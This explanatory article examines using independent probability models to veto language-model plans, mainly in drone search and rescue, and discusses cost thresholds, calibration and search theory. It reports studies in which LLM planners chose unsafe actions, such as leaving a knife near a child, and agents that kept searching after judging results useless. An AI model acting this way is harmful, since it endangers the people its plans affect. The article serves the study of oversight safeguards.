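# Using independent domain probability models to veto language model plans

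## What a domain-model veto is

A domain-model veto is a safeguard for systems in which a language model makes plans. A second model, built independently using statistics about the task, estimates the probability that a plan will achieve its purpose, and a rule blocks plans that score too low. Researchers have worked on versions for search and rescue, medicine and navigation.

Take a search for a three-year-old girl who has been missing for three hours on sloping ground in Kittitas County, Washington. She was wearing a red sweater, hat and mittens. A drone photographs a pair of red mittens about 90 metres from where she was last seen, in low vegetation near a stream. A language model judges from the photograph that the mittens are probably hers and proposes that a drone search the stream bank next. Before any drone changes course, a program looks up the stream bank on a probability map of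 where the child could be by now. If the probability there is high, the search goes ahead. If it is low, the drones continue as before and a person reviews the proposal.

*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell and colleagues, 2025) tests such a system on ten scenarios, including this one. The clue and the terrain come from the paper, but the stream-bank plan is an illustration. The *planner* is a chain of language and vision models that captions the photograph, rates the clue's relevance, picks areas to search and decides who should search them. The *domain model* is the program that produces the map. It contains no language model and works from the terrain, the child's profile, the time elapsed and the *last known point*, the place where she was last known to be.

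The domain model has a *veto*, meaning it can reject a plan but cannot replace it with another. This restriction is a design choice. A map that scores every area could send the drones to the best one, but then unusual, informative clues, which the language model is there to interpret, would count only as far as the map's builders had foreseen them.

### Prior, posterior and calibration

A probability map divides the ground into cells and gives each one a probability that the missing person is there. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026), for instance, uses cells of 30 by 30 metres, and the values over the whole map sum to 1. Adding up the values in an area gives the probability that the person is in that area, which search planners call its *probability of area*.

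The map as it stands before a piece of evidence comes in is the *prior*; the map afterwards is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them: multiply each area's prior by the probability of seeing this evidence if the person were in that area, then rescale so that everything sums to 1 again. Suppose the stream bank starts at 10%, and mittens at that spot are three times as likely if the girl is now at the stream as if she is anywhere else. The posterior for the bank is (0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1), or 25%. The plan to search the bank has not changed, but it now looks two and a half times as good, so it matters a great deal whether the check consults the map before or after the mittens have altered it. (The numbers are invented, and Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues adjust their map by a smoother method than this one. The effect near the clue is the same.)

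*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns 25% to many areas over many searches, the missing person should be in about a quarter of them. A model can rank areas correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example by assigning 60% to areas where the person is found 25% of the time. This would not affect a check that uses only the ranking, but it would affect one that blocks everything under a fixed probability, because the threshold would no longer correspond to the frequency its designers intended.

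### The definition

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues call their safeguard a Cognition Envelope and define it as a tuple (d, e, M, s, G), in which s = M(d, e). In the mitten case the parts are these:

- **d**, the candidate decision, is the proposal to search the stream bank.
- **e**, the evidence, is the girl's profile, the last known point, the three hours elapsed, the terrain, and the mittens with their location.
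- **M**, the semantic model, is the domain model, which evaluates d in the light of e.
- **s**, the acceptability signal, is what M returns. Here it has three components: the bank's rank among all candidate areas, the ratio of its score to the best area's score, and a measure of how spread out the map is, running from 0 (sharply peaked) to 1 (complete uncertainty).
- **G**, the *gate*, is the rule that turns s into a verdict: accept the plan, send it to a human for review, or reject it.

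In a domain-model veto, M assigns probabilities. The definition is broader and allows M to be any checker outside the language model. For cancer treatment, the same paper sketches an M that looks up each proposed drug in databases of tumour mutations and in clinical guidelines, then returns a grade of evidence.

Separating M from G helps when something goes wrong. A good plan can be blocked because M is poor, or because M is fine but the threshold in G is too strict, and the two problems need different repairs.

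### Four outcomes

The gate is meant to block wrong plans. When it passes a right plan, it only delays it. The two failures are the *missed error*, a wrong plan that the gate lets through, and the *false veto*, a right plan that it blocks.

How often a gate blocks plans gives no information about how often it is right to. Imagine 100 plans of which 20 are wrong, and two gates that each block 25:

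| Outcome | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan, passed | 70 | 60 |
| Right plan, blocked (false veto) | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong plan, passed (missed error) | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong plan, blocked | 15 | 5 |

Gate A blocks three-quarters of the wrong plans. Gate B blocks a quarter of the right plans and a quarter of the wrong ones, which is no better than chance. Readers can't distinguish the two gates by blocking rate alone, yet that is the figure most published trials report, including the search and rescue trial of the mitten system.

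To fill in such a table, someone has to decide which plans were wrong, and this is hard to do for a search. Kittitas County (2023) reported a real case much like the scenario, in which a three-year-old girl wandered from a remote house into sagebrush and a sheriff's drone pilot spotted her about two hours later in a shallow ravine some 300 yards away. In hindsight, the right plan was to search the ravine. But the best plan available may be to search an area with only a 25% chance of containing the person, and that search will usually fail. An evaluation can count a plan as wrong because the person was elsewhere, or because a competent searcher with the same evidence would not have made it. These two counts will differ, and the domain model can at best detect plans that are wrong in the second sense.

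### Three other ways to check a plan

The simplest alternative is to have the planner criticise its own plan. This works better than its reputation suggests, at least where someone has written the rules down. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro had to stack blocks into a required arrangement. It checked each of its moves against the stated conditions for that move and tried again if it found a fault. This raised its success rate from 49.8% to 89.3% without outside help.

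No rule in a prompt can determine how far a tired three-year-old gets through brush in three hours. If the planner's estimate is wrong, it will use the same wrong estimate when it critiques the plan. Asking repeatedly does not help much either, because extra samples can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*).

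Self-criticism can also reduce task success. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models household tasks in simulated rooms with about twelve hazards each, and asked them to look for dangers in their plans and revise before anything ran. Hazard-free plans became more common for eight of the nine models, but task success fell for all nine. The share of plans that were both safe and successful rose for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 53.5% to 63.8%), and fell for five, including GPT-5-mini (from 53.1% to 48.2%). It is unknown whether a domain model would do better than self-criticism on the same plans. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues hypothesize that it would, but they did not compare the two directly.

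*CAPSafe* also supports having a separate model criticise plans. Qwen3-32B correctly classified 92.6% of single actions as safe or unsafe, yet only about half of its own plans were free of hazards. Part of that gap arises because mishandling any one of twelve hazards makes a plan unsafe. Still, recognising a danger seems to be easier than planning around it, and a second language model acting as judge only has to recognise it.

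*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to check plans for safety. The model takes the instruction, the complete plan and a picture of the scene, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Because it checks the whole plan, it can catch dangers that no single step contains, such as lighting a burner and then setting napkins down beside the stove. On test sets balanced between safe and unsafe plans, it was right 87% of the time. General-purpose models without such training can do much worse. In *EMBGuard* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 55.5 at spotting potential risks, while human annotators scored 85.6.

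A judge of this kind can notice hazards that nobody thought to list, which a domain model cannot do. Its weakness in the mitten case is that the picture and the plan both look reasonable. If there are mittens near a stream, a judge with the same general knowledge as the planner will probably agree that searching the stream is sensible. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues that language models used as judges tend to share errors. A calculation of walking times over that ground could expose the mistake.

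Fixed physical limits are the oldest check and the easiest to trust. A geofence, for example, is a boundary on the map that a drone may not cross. More elaborate versions monitor the main controller and hand control to a simpler, verified controller when the monitor detects a violation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) places this arrangement at the base of its scheme for assuring such systems. These limits don't use an estimate of where the child is, so they cannot detect a pointless search.

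*A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone scheduler that divides decisions between a language model and a fixed rule. The language model ranks cells to search using clues such as a distress caller's report of running water. The rule then allows a flight only if the battery has enough charge for the trip out, the search, the trip home and a margin. If the language model picks the wrong stream, the rule will still approve a flight that the battery can cover, so the drone may fly safely but search the wrong place.

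A domain model has the opposite blind spots. It would approve flying into a power line if the line were above the most likely cell on the map. It doesn't account for privacy, or for battery life unless someone adds it (the mitten system has a separate check for that). Bad evidence can also make it wrong. In the mitten system, the map shifts towards a clue once the planner rates the clue relevant, so a mitten dropped by another child would mislead the planner and make the map less accurate.

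### How often working plans are unsafe

The best measurement of how much an outside check would need to catch in language models' plans comes from robotics. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on written planning tasks for robots. One task is to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but endangers the child, so the safe plan is to put it in a drawer. Each model received a full description of the situation, including that the child was near the table, but no list of dangerous actions. A program, rather than a language model, then ran every plan step by step and recorded whether it reached the goal (was *feasible*) and whether it set off a danger on the way.

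Five planners produced feasible plans on more than 90% of the tasks:

| Planner | Feasible plans | Share of feasible plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

The other eighteen were GPT-5.1, the standard version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, seven Qwen models and nine Llama models. Zhang and colleagues accessed the proprietary models in November 2025, and newer ones have since been released. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as robot agents, but it scored how well they did the task, not how safely they planned, so its results can't be used to update the table.

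Better planning alone may not close the gap. Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasible plans, but only 4.5 points on a measure of whether the model avoided danger, regardless of whether its plan worked. GPT-5 and the two Gemini models performed well above that trend, but the published descriptions of their training aren't detailed enough to explain why.

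The percentages come from 1,044 tasks that the researchers selected from a pool of 12,279 because they were hard for a panel of seven models, so the percentages should not be read as everyday failure rates. The planners also worked without a checker of any kind.

The study supports outside checks in general more than it supports domain-model vetoes. A judge or a written rule could catch the knife on the table, but a map of likely locations would not help. A domain model is built to catch a different failure, a harmless search of a place the child could hardly have reached. The benchmark does not test for that failure because its tasks have no uncertain outcomes.

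## Deciding whether a veto is worth having

Suppose a planner makes 1,000 plans and 100 of them are wrong. A gate blocks 70% of the wrong plans and 15% of the right ones. It blocks 70 wrong plans and 135 right ones, so 34% of its vetoes are correct. If the developers switch to a planner that makes only 20 wrong plans in 1,000 and leave the gate unchanged, it blocks 14 wrong plans and 147 right ones, so 9% of its vetoes are correct.

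These figures are invented, but the effect is well known in computer security. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The same is true of a gate when wrong plans are rare. If the gate caught all 20 of the better planner's wrong plans, only 12% of its vetoes would be correct. Cutting false vetoes from 15% to 5% of right plans would raise the figure to 22%, even if the gate caught no more wrong plans than it does now.

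A veto can still be worth having when most of the plans it blocks are good, just as a smoke alarm is worth keeping even if cooking sets it off more often than fire does. Whether 34% or 9% correct vetoes is good enough depends on how much harm comes from blocking a good plan compared with letting a bad one through.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a plan is wrong, given the signal from the domain model. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a right plan and C_wrong the cost of carrying out a wrong one, and count the two correct outcomes as free. On average, blocking the plan costs (1 − p) × C_block and letting it through costs p × C_wrong. Blocking is cheaper when

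p × C_wrong > (1 − p) × C_block,

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_wrong).

If a false veto costs 1 and a missed error costs 9, the threshold is 1/10. A plan blocked by the gate has a 34% chance of being wrong under the first planner, so the veto pays. Under the second planner the chance is 9%, and it doesn't. The totals agree:

| Per 1,000 plans | First planner | Better planner |
|---|---|---|
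| Wrong plans | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong plans blocked | 70 | 14 |
| Right plans blocked | 135 | 147 |
| Cost without the gate | 900 | 180 |
| Cost with the gate | 405 | 201 |

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and points out that it can be rational to refuse something that is probably fine. Elkan's example is a credit card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment loses the bank its 2% margin and annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at $20. Approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount and forgoes a $20 benefit from catching the fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. By the same reasoning, a plan to send one drone 200 metres and a plan to redirect the whole fleet should have different veto thresholds.

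Medicine has an equivalent rule, though doctors have not used it widely. In Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If B is 9 and H is 1, the threshold is again 10%.

The hard part is getting anyone to state the costs. How many minutes of a drone's time is a missed child worth? *Decision curve analysis*, a method for judging medical tests, approaches the problem from the other end and asks for the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not below that. His answer implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A search coordinator could answer the same sort of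 question about plans. With the answer t in hand, the net benefit of a gate over n plans is

correct vetoes / n − (false vetoes / n) × t / (1 − t).

At t = 10%, using the example gate with the first planner is equivalent to stopping 55 wrong plans per 1,000 without blocking any correct ones. With the second planner, the equivalent figure is about minus 2, so the gate is slightly worse than having no gate.

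The p in the rule is the share of plans that turn out to be wrong when the domain model gives a similar output, and somebody has to estimate it from past cases. The easiest mistake is to use the output itself as p. A 3% chance that the girl is at the stream bank does not mean a 97% chance that the plan is wrong, since even the best plan may be likely to fail. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the classic rule for declining to classify a case is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which they never are in practice.

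The cost estimates can also be wrong. Elkan insists on measuring all costs from the same baseline. Suppose each veto takes up reviewer time that costs 0.5, whether or not the plan was right. A false veto then costs 1.5, and a correct veto saves only 8.5 of the 9 that the wrong plan would have cost. The threshold therefore rises from 10% to 15%. Counting the reviewer's time only for false vetoes would give a threshold of 14%, which is a small error here but would be a large one if reviews were expensive.

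In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn against double counting. The medical formula fails when the disease is defined by the outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent, because the outcome then enters both the probability and the loss. A search team would make this mistake if it called a plan wrong whenever the rescue came late and then multiplied by a loss that already averaged over the chance of a late rescue. They also show that the threshold depends on the decision-maker's values. In their version of the model, a patient who weighs the harms of treatment twice as heavily as its benefits has twice the threshold. For a veto, someone therefore has to decide whether the missing person's family, the drone operator or the county sets the size of each loss.

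### Why a better planner changes the answer

Elkan also proved how a probability should change when only the base rate changes. Here, the odds that a blocked plan is wrong change by the same factor as the odds for all plans. With the first planner, the odds that a blocked plan was wrong were 70:135. The better planner cut the overall odds of a wrong plan from 10:90 to 2:98, a factor of about 5.4. Dividing 70:135 by that factor gives 14:147, the odds for blocked plans with the better planner. For this gate and these costs, the veto stops being worth having once fewer than about 2.3% of plans are wrong.

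The calculation assumes that the gate still catches 70% of the remaining errors, which is probably too high because a better planner is likely to stop making the obvious mistakes first. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this with language models checking other models' answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves and made surface slips, whereas strong ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake. If the gate's catch rate fell to 17%, it would stop three or four of the better planner's 20 wrong plans along with the same 147 right ones, and about 2% of its vetoes would be correct.

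A domain model may hold up better than this. It doesn't read the planner's reasoning, so a persuasive argument for a bad plan can't affect its estimate. But if the better planner has learned how far a toddler can walk, checking its plans against the map will catch fewer errors. Tests in navigation have also found that gains shrink as planners improve.

Developers have to re-evaluate a veto whenever they replace the planner, because a veto that helped with the old planner may mostly block good plans from the new one. If it does, raising the threshold so that only the most extreme signals trigger a block could leave a smaller set of vetoes that are still worth having. The veto may also become more useful again if people trust the better planner with harder searches and the share of wrong plans rises.

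### When blocking is the dangerous choice

So far C_block has been a fixed number, but in a rescue it can change by the minute. Rauch, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020*, studied 1,643 people whose head and chest were buried by avalanches. They estimated that the probability of survival falls steeply with burial time, from 91% after 10 minutes to 76% after 15 and 31% after 30. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the 15-minute figure runs from 54% to 98%.

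A planner might send a drone to one part of the avalanche debris 10 minutes after the slide, and a gate might hold the plan for a five-minute review. Rescuers at sea calculate the chance of a successful search by multiplying the probabilities that the search area contains the person, that the search detects them if they are there, and that they are still alive. *The Impact of the Improved Search Object Detection* uses this formula for people in cold water. Suppose the area has a 50% chance of containing the buried skier and the search would detect them 80% of the time. If the skier's chance of being alive falls from 90% to 75% during the review, the chance of a live rescue falls from 36% to 30%. False vetoes in this situation would mean six fewer live rescues per hundred searches.

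The computation need not take long. In the tests by Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues, the map took 3 seconds on average for a region of about one square kilometre and a minute for one of 66 square kilometres. Most of the delay would come from waiting for a person to look.

A five-minute delay matters much less for people who are lost than for people who are buried. Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU, 2007) studied Oregon search records from 1997 to 2003 and found that survival was high among people found within 17 hours of being reported missing, and that 99% of those found alive were found within 51 hours. The same gate could therefore be worth having in a search for a hiker but harmful after an avalanche. After an avalanche, the drone should probably fly while the reviewer looks at the plan, so the gate would serve as an alarm instead of a veto.

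Hospitals have run into this problem with much simpler checks. In a trial in Philadelphia, a computer system raised a "nearly hard stop" alert, stronger than the usual warning, when doctors ordered the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it, though none came to harm. The trial was an exception, as almost all of the 69 studies in the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported that alerts improved prescribing. But a way to let exceptions through becomes more important as a block becomes more effective.

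### Four ways to use the same map

A veto can beat having no check at all and still be a poor use of the domain model. Return to the mittens, and suppose the planner gives the stream bank a 60% chance of containing the girl. The map gives it 4%, and its best area, a trail, has 20%. The map could influence the search in any of these ways:

| Use of the map | What happens |
|---|---|
| Veto | The gate blocks the plan and the drones continue as before. |
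| Averaging | With equal weights, the bank gets 32%, and the system plans from that number. |
| Re-ranking | The planner offers the bank, the trail and a thicket, and the drones search whichever scores highest on the map. |
| Tool | The planner sees the 4% and decides for itself whether to change the plan. |

The veto uses the least information. It reduces the map to a yes or no, so it rejects a plan that narrowly misses the threshold just as it rejects one that would require the girl to have crossed a cliff. It also discards the planner's 60%, which may reflect real information about the mittens, and leaves the trail unsearched even though the trail ranked highest on the map.

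*Averaging* keeps all of this, and the best argument for it is that a weak forecaster can improve a strong one. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) took 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had forecasts from betting markets, crowds or statistical models, and asked four language models for their own probabilities. After calibration, the best language model's squared error was 24.94% higher than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the two still gave an error 3.35% lower than that of the existing forecasts alone.

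The algebra shows when this works. Write g for the existing forecast, f for the language model's, and y for the outcome (1 or 0). The combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), so λ = 0 ignores the language model and λ = 1 ignores everything else. The value of λ that minimises the average squared error is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²],

where E means the average over all questions. The top line measures whether the language model tends to sit above the existing forecast when that forecast is too low, and below it when it is too high. If so, λ is positive and moving towards the language model helps. If the disagreements have nothing to do with the errors, λ is zero, however large the disagreements are. A veto treats disagreement as a sign that the planner is wrong; averaging uses past cases to find out which of the two it usually signals.

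Even crude averages do well when errors are partly independent, because some of the errors cancel. *TimeSeek* (2026) traces this result to 1969 work on combining forecasts, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the plain mean of ten forecasts did substantially better than one picked at random. Averaging is hard to apply to planning in practice because the planner has to give probabilities for the same areas as the map, and choosing the weights requires a record of outcomes. Tiwari and colleagues' method doesn't adjust the existing forecast until 150 questions have been resolved, and a county search team might need many years to complete that many searches.

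*Re-ranking* needs only several options from the planner, not probabilities, and it always produces a plan. The mitten planner already produces a prioritised list of areas, so the change would be small. There is decent evidence that choosing among many attempts can make up for a weak planner. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o discard the answers it judged wrong from 64 attempts at each mathematics problem, the gap between a small model and one three times its size shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. A map might do better or worse than GPT-4o, which is a language model. The drawback is that the domain model now chooses the plan. If it overrates marshland, more options from the planner make it more likely that one of them is a marsh, and the drones will go there.

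Giving the planner the map as a *tool* lets it weigh the 4% against facts the map leaves out and change its plan before anyone has to block it. This looks like the best option in principle, but language models don't reliably act on what they know. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven language model agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents called these failed results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one when left to itself, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer.

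Writing the stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly, but the rule worked for every model once a program outside the agent enforced it. This is a fairly direct argument for a veto, although the task was answering questions rather than planning. Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence even without prompting, so newer models may need enforcement less. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in simple grid worlds, where the models often represented their situation more reliably than they acted on it.

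Language models can also fail in the opposite way, by deferring too readily to a tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which eleven models accepted a tool's verdict and none challenged a spatial impossibility in the case. A planner that deferred to the map like this would add nothing to it. Even a milder influence can reduce the benefit of using both. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the language models the existing forecast first, the gain available from combining the two fell by about half. A team that wants an independent veto should therefore be cautious about also giving the planner the map, since a plan written to agree with the map will pass a check against it.

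### Why a veto is easier to audit

With a veto, an investigator can look up the evidence, signal and threshold behind a blocked plan and rerun the check to see whether the verdict follows from them. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recommend logging the inputs, checks applied, confidence and outcome of every decision for this reason. Averaging the two models' outputs also leaves a record, but every plan then depends partly on both models, so it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake such as sending the drone to the wrong valley. If the planner uses the domain model as a tool, the log shows that the planner looked at the map but not whether the map changed the plan.

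A veto also limits the damage a bad domain model can do. However wrong the map is, a veto based on it can only trigger the default or let through a plan that would have gone ahead anyway. Re-ranking plans with the same map can send drones to places the planner had ranked last.

Once the gate blocks a plan, nobody finds out how it would have turned out, so false vetoes are harder to count than missed errors. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues also warn of false assurance, where people assume an approved plan has passed checks that the gate never made.

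### Conditions that favour a veto

The case for a veto is strongest under four conditions.

1. **Wrong plans are costly, or nobody can undo them.** With the first planner in the example, the gate is worth having if a missed error costs between about 2 and 25 times as much as a false veto. Below that range it is cheaper to let everything through. Above it, even the plans that pass are too risky, because 30 of those 795 are wrong, and a person should check them all. With the better planner, the range runs from about 10 to 140.
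2. **Something safe happens when the gate blocks a plan.** A drone that continues its previous search is a good default. A patient who goes without a needed antibiotic is not, and neither is a buried skier waiting for a reviewer.
3. **The task is stable, and someone records how it turns out.** The 70% and the 15% have to come from somewhere. If the terrain, the planner or the kind of missing person keeps changing, last year's rates won't describe this year's gate.
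4. **The domain model is informative about the errors this planner makes.** A check can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the planner's favourite ones, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out, so developers have to test it on the planner's own mistakes and not on invented ones. For language models, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and hardly at all when strong models checked themselves. A map built from walking speeds is more different still, which is encouraging but proves nothing about its usefulness. A cheap first test is to collect some of the planner's real plans, right and wrong, and see whether the wrong ones score lower on the map. If they don't, no threshold will rescue the veto.

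## Building the probability model, with search theory as the example

The mitten system's map draws on search theory, the mathematics of looking for something whose position is uncertain. The theory dates from the Second World War, and the mathematician Bernard Koopman later published it openly in three papers, ending with *The Theory of Search* (1957). Lawrence Stone later wrote a textbook on how to divide a limited search effort, and helped apply the theory to a lost nuclear submarine, a sunken treasure ship and an airliner.

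### Probability of success and failed searches

A search's *probability of success* is the probability of area, p, multiplied by the *probability of detection*, d, which is the chance that the search would find the person if they were there. If there is a 20% chance that the girl is on the stream bank, and a 90% chance that a drone would spot her there, searching the bank with the drone has an 18% chance of success.

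Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, give the general form. Divide the ground into cells, let p(j) be the probability for cell j, and let b_j(z) be the probability that z hours of searching cell j would find the object if it were there. With T hours available, the best plan chooses the hours z_j for each cell so as to maximise

Σ b_j(z_j) × p(j),

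while the hours add up to no more than T.

Searching the same area for longer usually brings diminishing returns, so the best plan often leaves the most likely area before searching it fully. Suppose each hour in an area has a 50% chance of finding someone who is there and whom earlier hours missed. In an area with p = 0.20, the first hour adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds 5. A first hour in an area with p = 0.12 adds 6, so the drone should go there for its second hour.

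A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Either the person is elsewhere, which has probability 1 − p, or the person is there and the search missed them, which has probability p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd, so the new probability for the searched area is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Dividing any other area's probability by 1 − pd gives its new, higher value.

Suppose a drone searches the stream bank and finds nothing. With p = 0.20 and d = 0.90, the bank's probability falls to 0.02 / 0.82, or 0.024. If the drone's camera had only an even chance of working that day, d is half of 0.90, or 0.45, and the probability falls to 0.11 / 0.91, or 0.12. If the planner proposes searching the bank again and the gate blocks anything below 0.05, the gate will veto the plan in the first case and allow it in the second, only because the map's builders trusted the camera less.

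Detection can be poor on land even when the equipment works. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* simulated searches in Yosemite where, because of tree cover, a drone had about a 40% chance of detecting the person when it searched the right cell. In one run, a drone searched that cell, missed the person and found them on a later visit. At a 40% detection rate, it takes four failed passes to lower the probability that the person is in an area from 0.20 to below 0.05, if the passes are independent. If thick canopy hides the person from every pass, even four failed passes are weak evidence that the person is elsewhere.

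### The search for Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. Its last messages put the wreck within 40 nautical miles of the last known position. The two flight recorders carried beacons that should have given off sound underwater, and crews on two ships listened for 31 days without hearing them. Sonar searches of the seabed in August 2009 and in the spring of 2010 also failed.

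In July 2010 the French accident investigators asked Stone and colleagues for a probability map. The team made the prior from a weighted mix of three scenarios. The first (35%) spread the probability evenly over the 40-mile circle. The second (35%) used nine earlier accidents in which an airliner went out of control at cruising height, and it put most of the probability near the last known position. The third (30%) traced the drift of recovered bodies back to the day of the crash. The team chose the weights by judgement, in discussion with the investigators.

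The team represented this prior as 75,000 possible wreck positions and updated it for each failed search in turn. They applied the formula above to each position, multiplying its weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, and then rescaled the weights.

For the listening search, that chance depended on the beacons. The team estimated that the ships would detect a working beacon within 1,730 metres at least 90% of the time, and that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash. The chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons was 92% if they survived or failed independently, and 72% if they always survived or failed together. The beacons were probably mounted close together, so the team gave more weight to the lower figure and used 77%. Each position within range of the ships' path therefore kept 23% of its weight.

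The team still doubted the beacons, so it drew a second map assuming that both had failed. In that case silence is not evidence of where the wreck is, and the map does not reduce the probability of the positions the ships had covered. The ratio of their probability to that of places the ships had never reached is more than four times as high as on the first map.

The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of the second map, in an area the listening ships had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon made no sound when investigators connected it to a charged battery.

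One find can't show that a method is accurate in general, and the second map looks especially good in hindsight. But the silent beacon is strong evidence of why the listening search failed. A gate built on the assumption that the beacon was working would have given lower scores to plans to search the right place, even if its assumptions about the sea were correct.

Two maps are also awkward for a gate, which needs one number. Stone (2014) agreed in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that a single *joint distribution* would have been better. Such a distribution assigns a probability to every combination of wreck position and beacon condition, so each failed search updates the probabilities of both.

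This matters when the drone repeats a search. Suppose it searches the bank three times with the same suspect camera. A broken camera would fail every time, and accounting for that possibility leaves the bank's probability at about 0.11 after three searches or thirty. Treating each search as a separate 45% chance of detection instead lowers the probability to 0.04 after three searches, and the gate vetoes a fourth.

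The search of the sea surface in the first six days had found no debris, and Stone and colleagues couldn't explain why. As a simpler safeguard, they assumed a 70% chance that this search had been useless. Under that assumption, even a search that seemed flawless could remove at most 30% of a position's weight. Builders of a domain model could set a similar limit for any search whose quality nobody has measured.

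### Why land is harder than sea

Searches at sea have the advantage of drift physics. The current carries a floating body, and the wind also pushes it, at a speed that researchers have measured. Stone and colleagues calculated the average downwind speed in centimetres per second as 1.17 times the wind speed in metres per second, plus 10.2. In a wind of 10 metres per second, this gives about 22 centimetres per second, or 0.8 kilometres an hour, on top of the current. A computer can move thousands of simulated bodies this way, with random variation in wind and current, and count how many end up in each place. According to Stone, the US Coast Guard uses software of this kind every day.

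Searches can work well when the delay is short. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (Angelis and Boukas, 2026) reports a method for finding people who have fallen overboard that succeeds more than 80% of the time, even if the drone sets out 20 minutes after the fall.

A physics-based model can still be wrong if its inputs are bad, though. Before the 2010 search for Flight 447, a group of oceanographers had also run the drift backwards. They discarded the paths that looked like outliers and drew a rectangle that was supposed to contain the wreck with 95% confidence, but the wreck was outside it. Stone and colleagues' own drift calculation allowed for more uncertainty in the currents and gave a distribution so wide that they had little confidence in it. In retrospect, Stone wrote, that distribution would have been a pretty good prior, and the rectangle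 was in one of its least probable regions. A veto based on the wide distribution would have been much safer than one based on the rectangle.

No equation predicts which way a lost person on land will turn. Search teams mostly use a set of distance rings instead, according to *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models* by Sava, Twardy and colleagues. Robert Koester's International Search and Rescue Incident Database holds records of past searches, sorted into 41 categories and subcategories of lost person. For each one, Koester published the distances from the starting point within which searchers had found 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of people. A coordinator looks up the matching category, such as "hiker, dry, mountainous", and draws four circles around the starting point with those distances as radii.

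The rings capture one very strong pattern, that most people don't get far. For hikers in dry mountains, the 95% ring has six times the radius of the 50% ring. The inner circle therefore covers about a thirty-sixth of the area inside the 95% ring but contains more than half of the finds there. Per square kilometre, the person is nearly 40 times as likely to be inside the inner circle as between the two rings.

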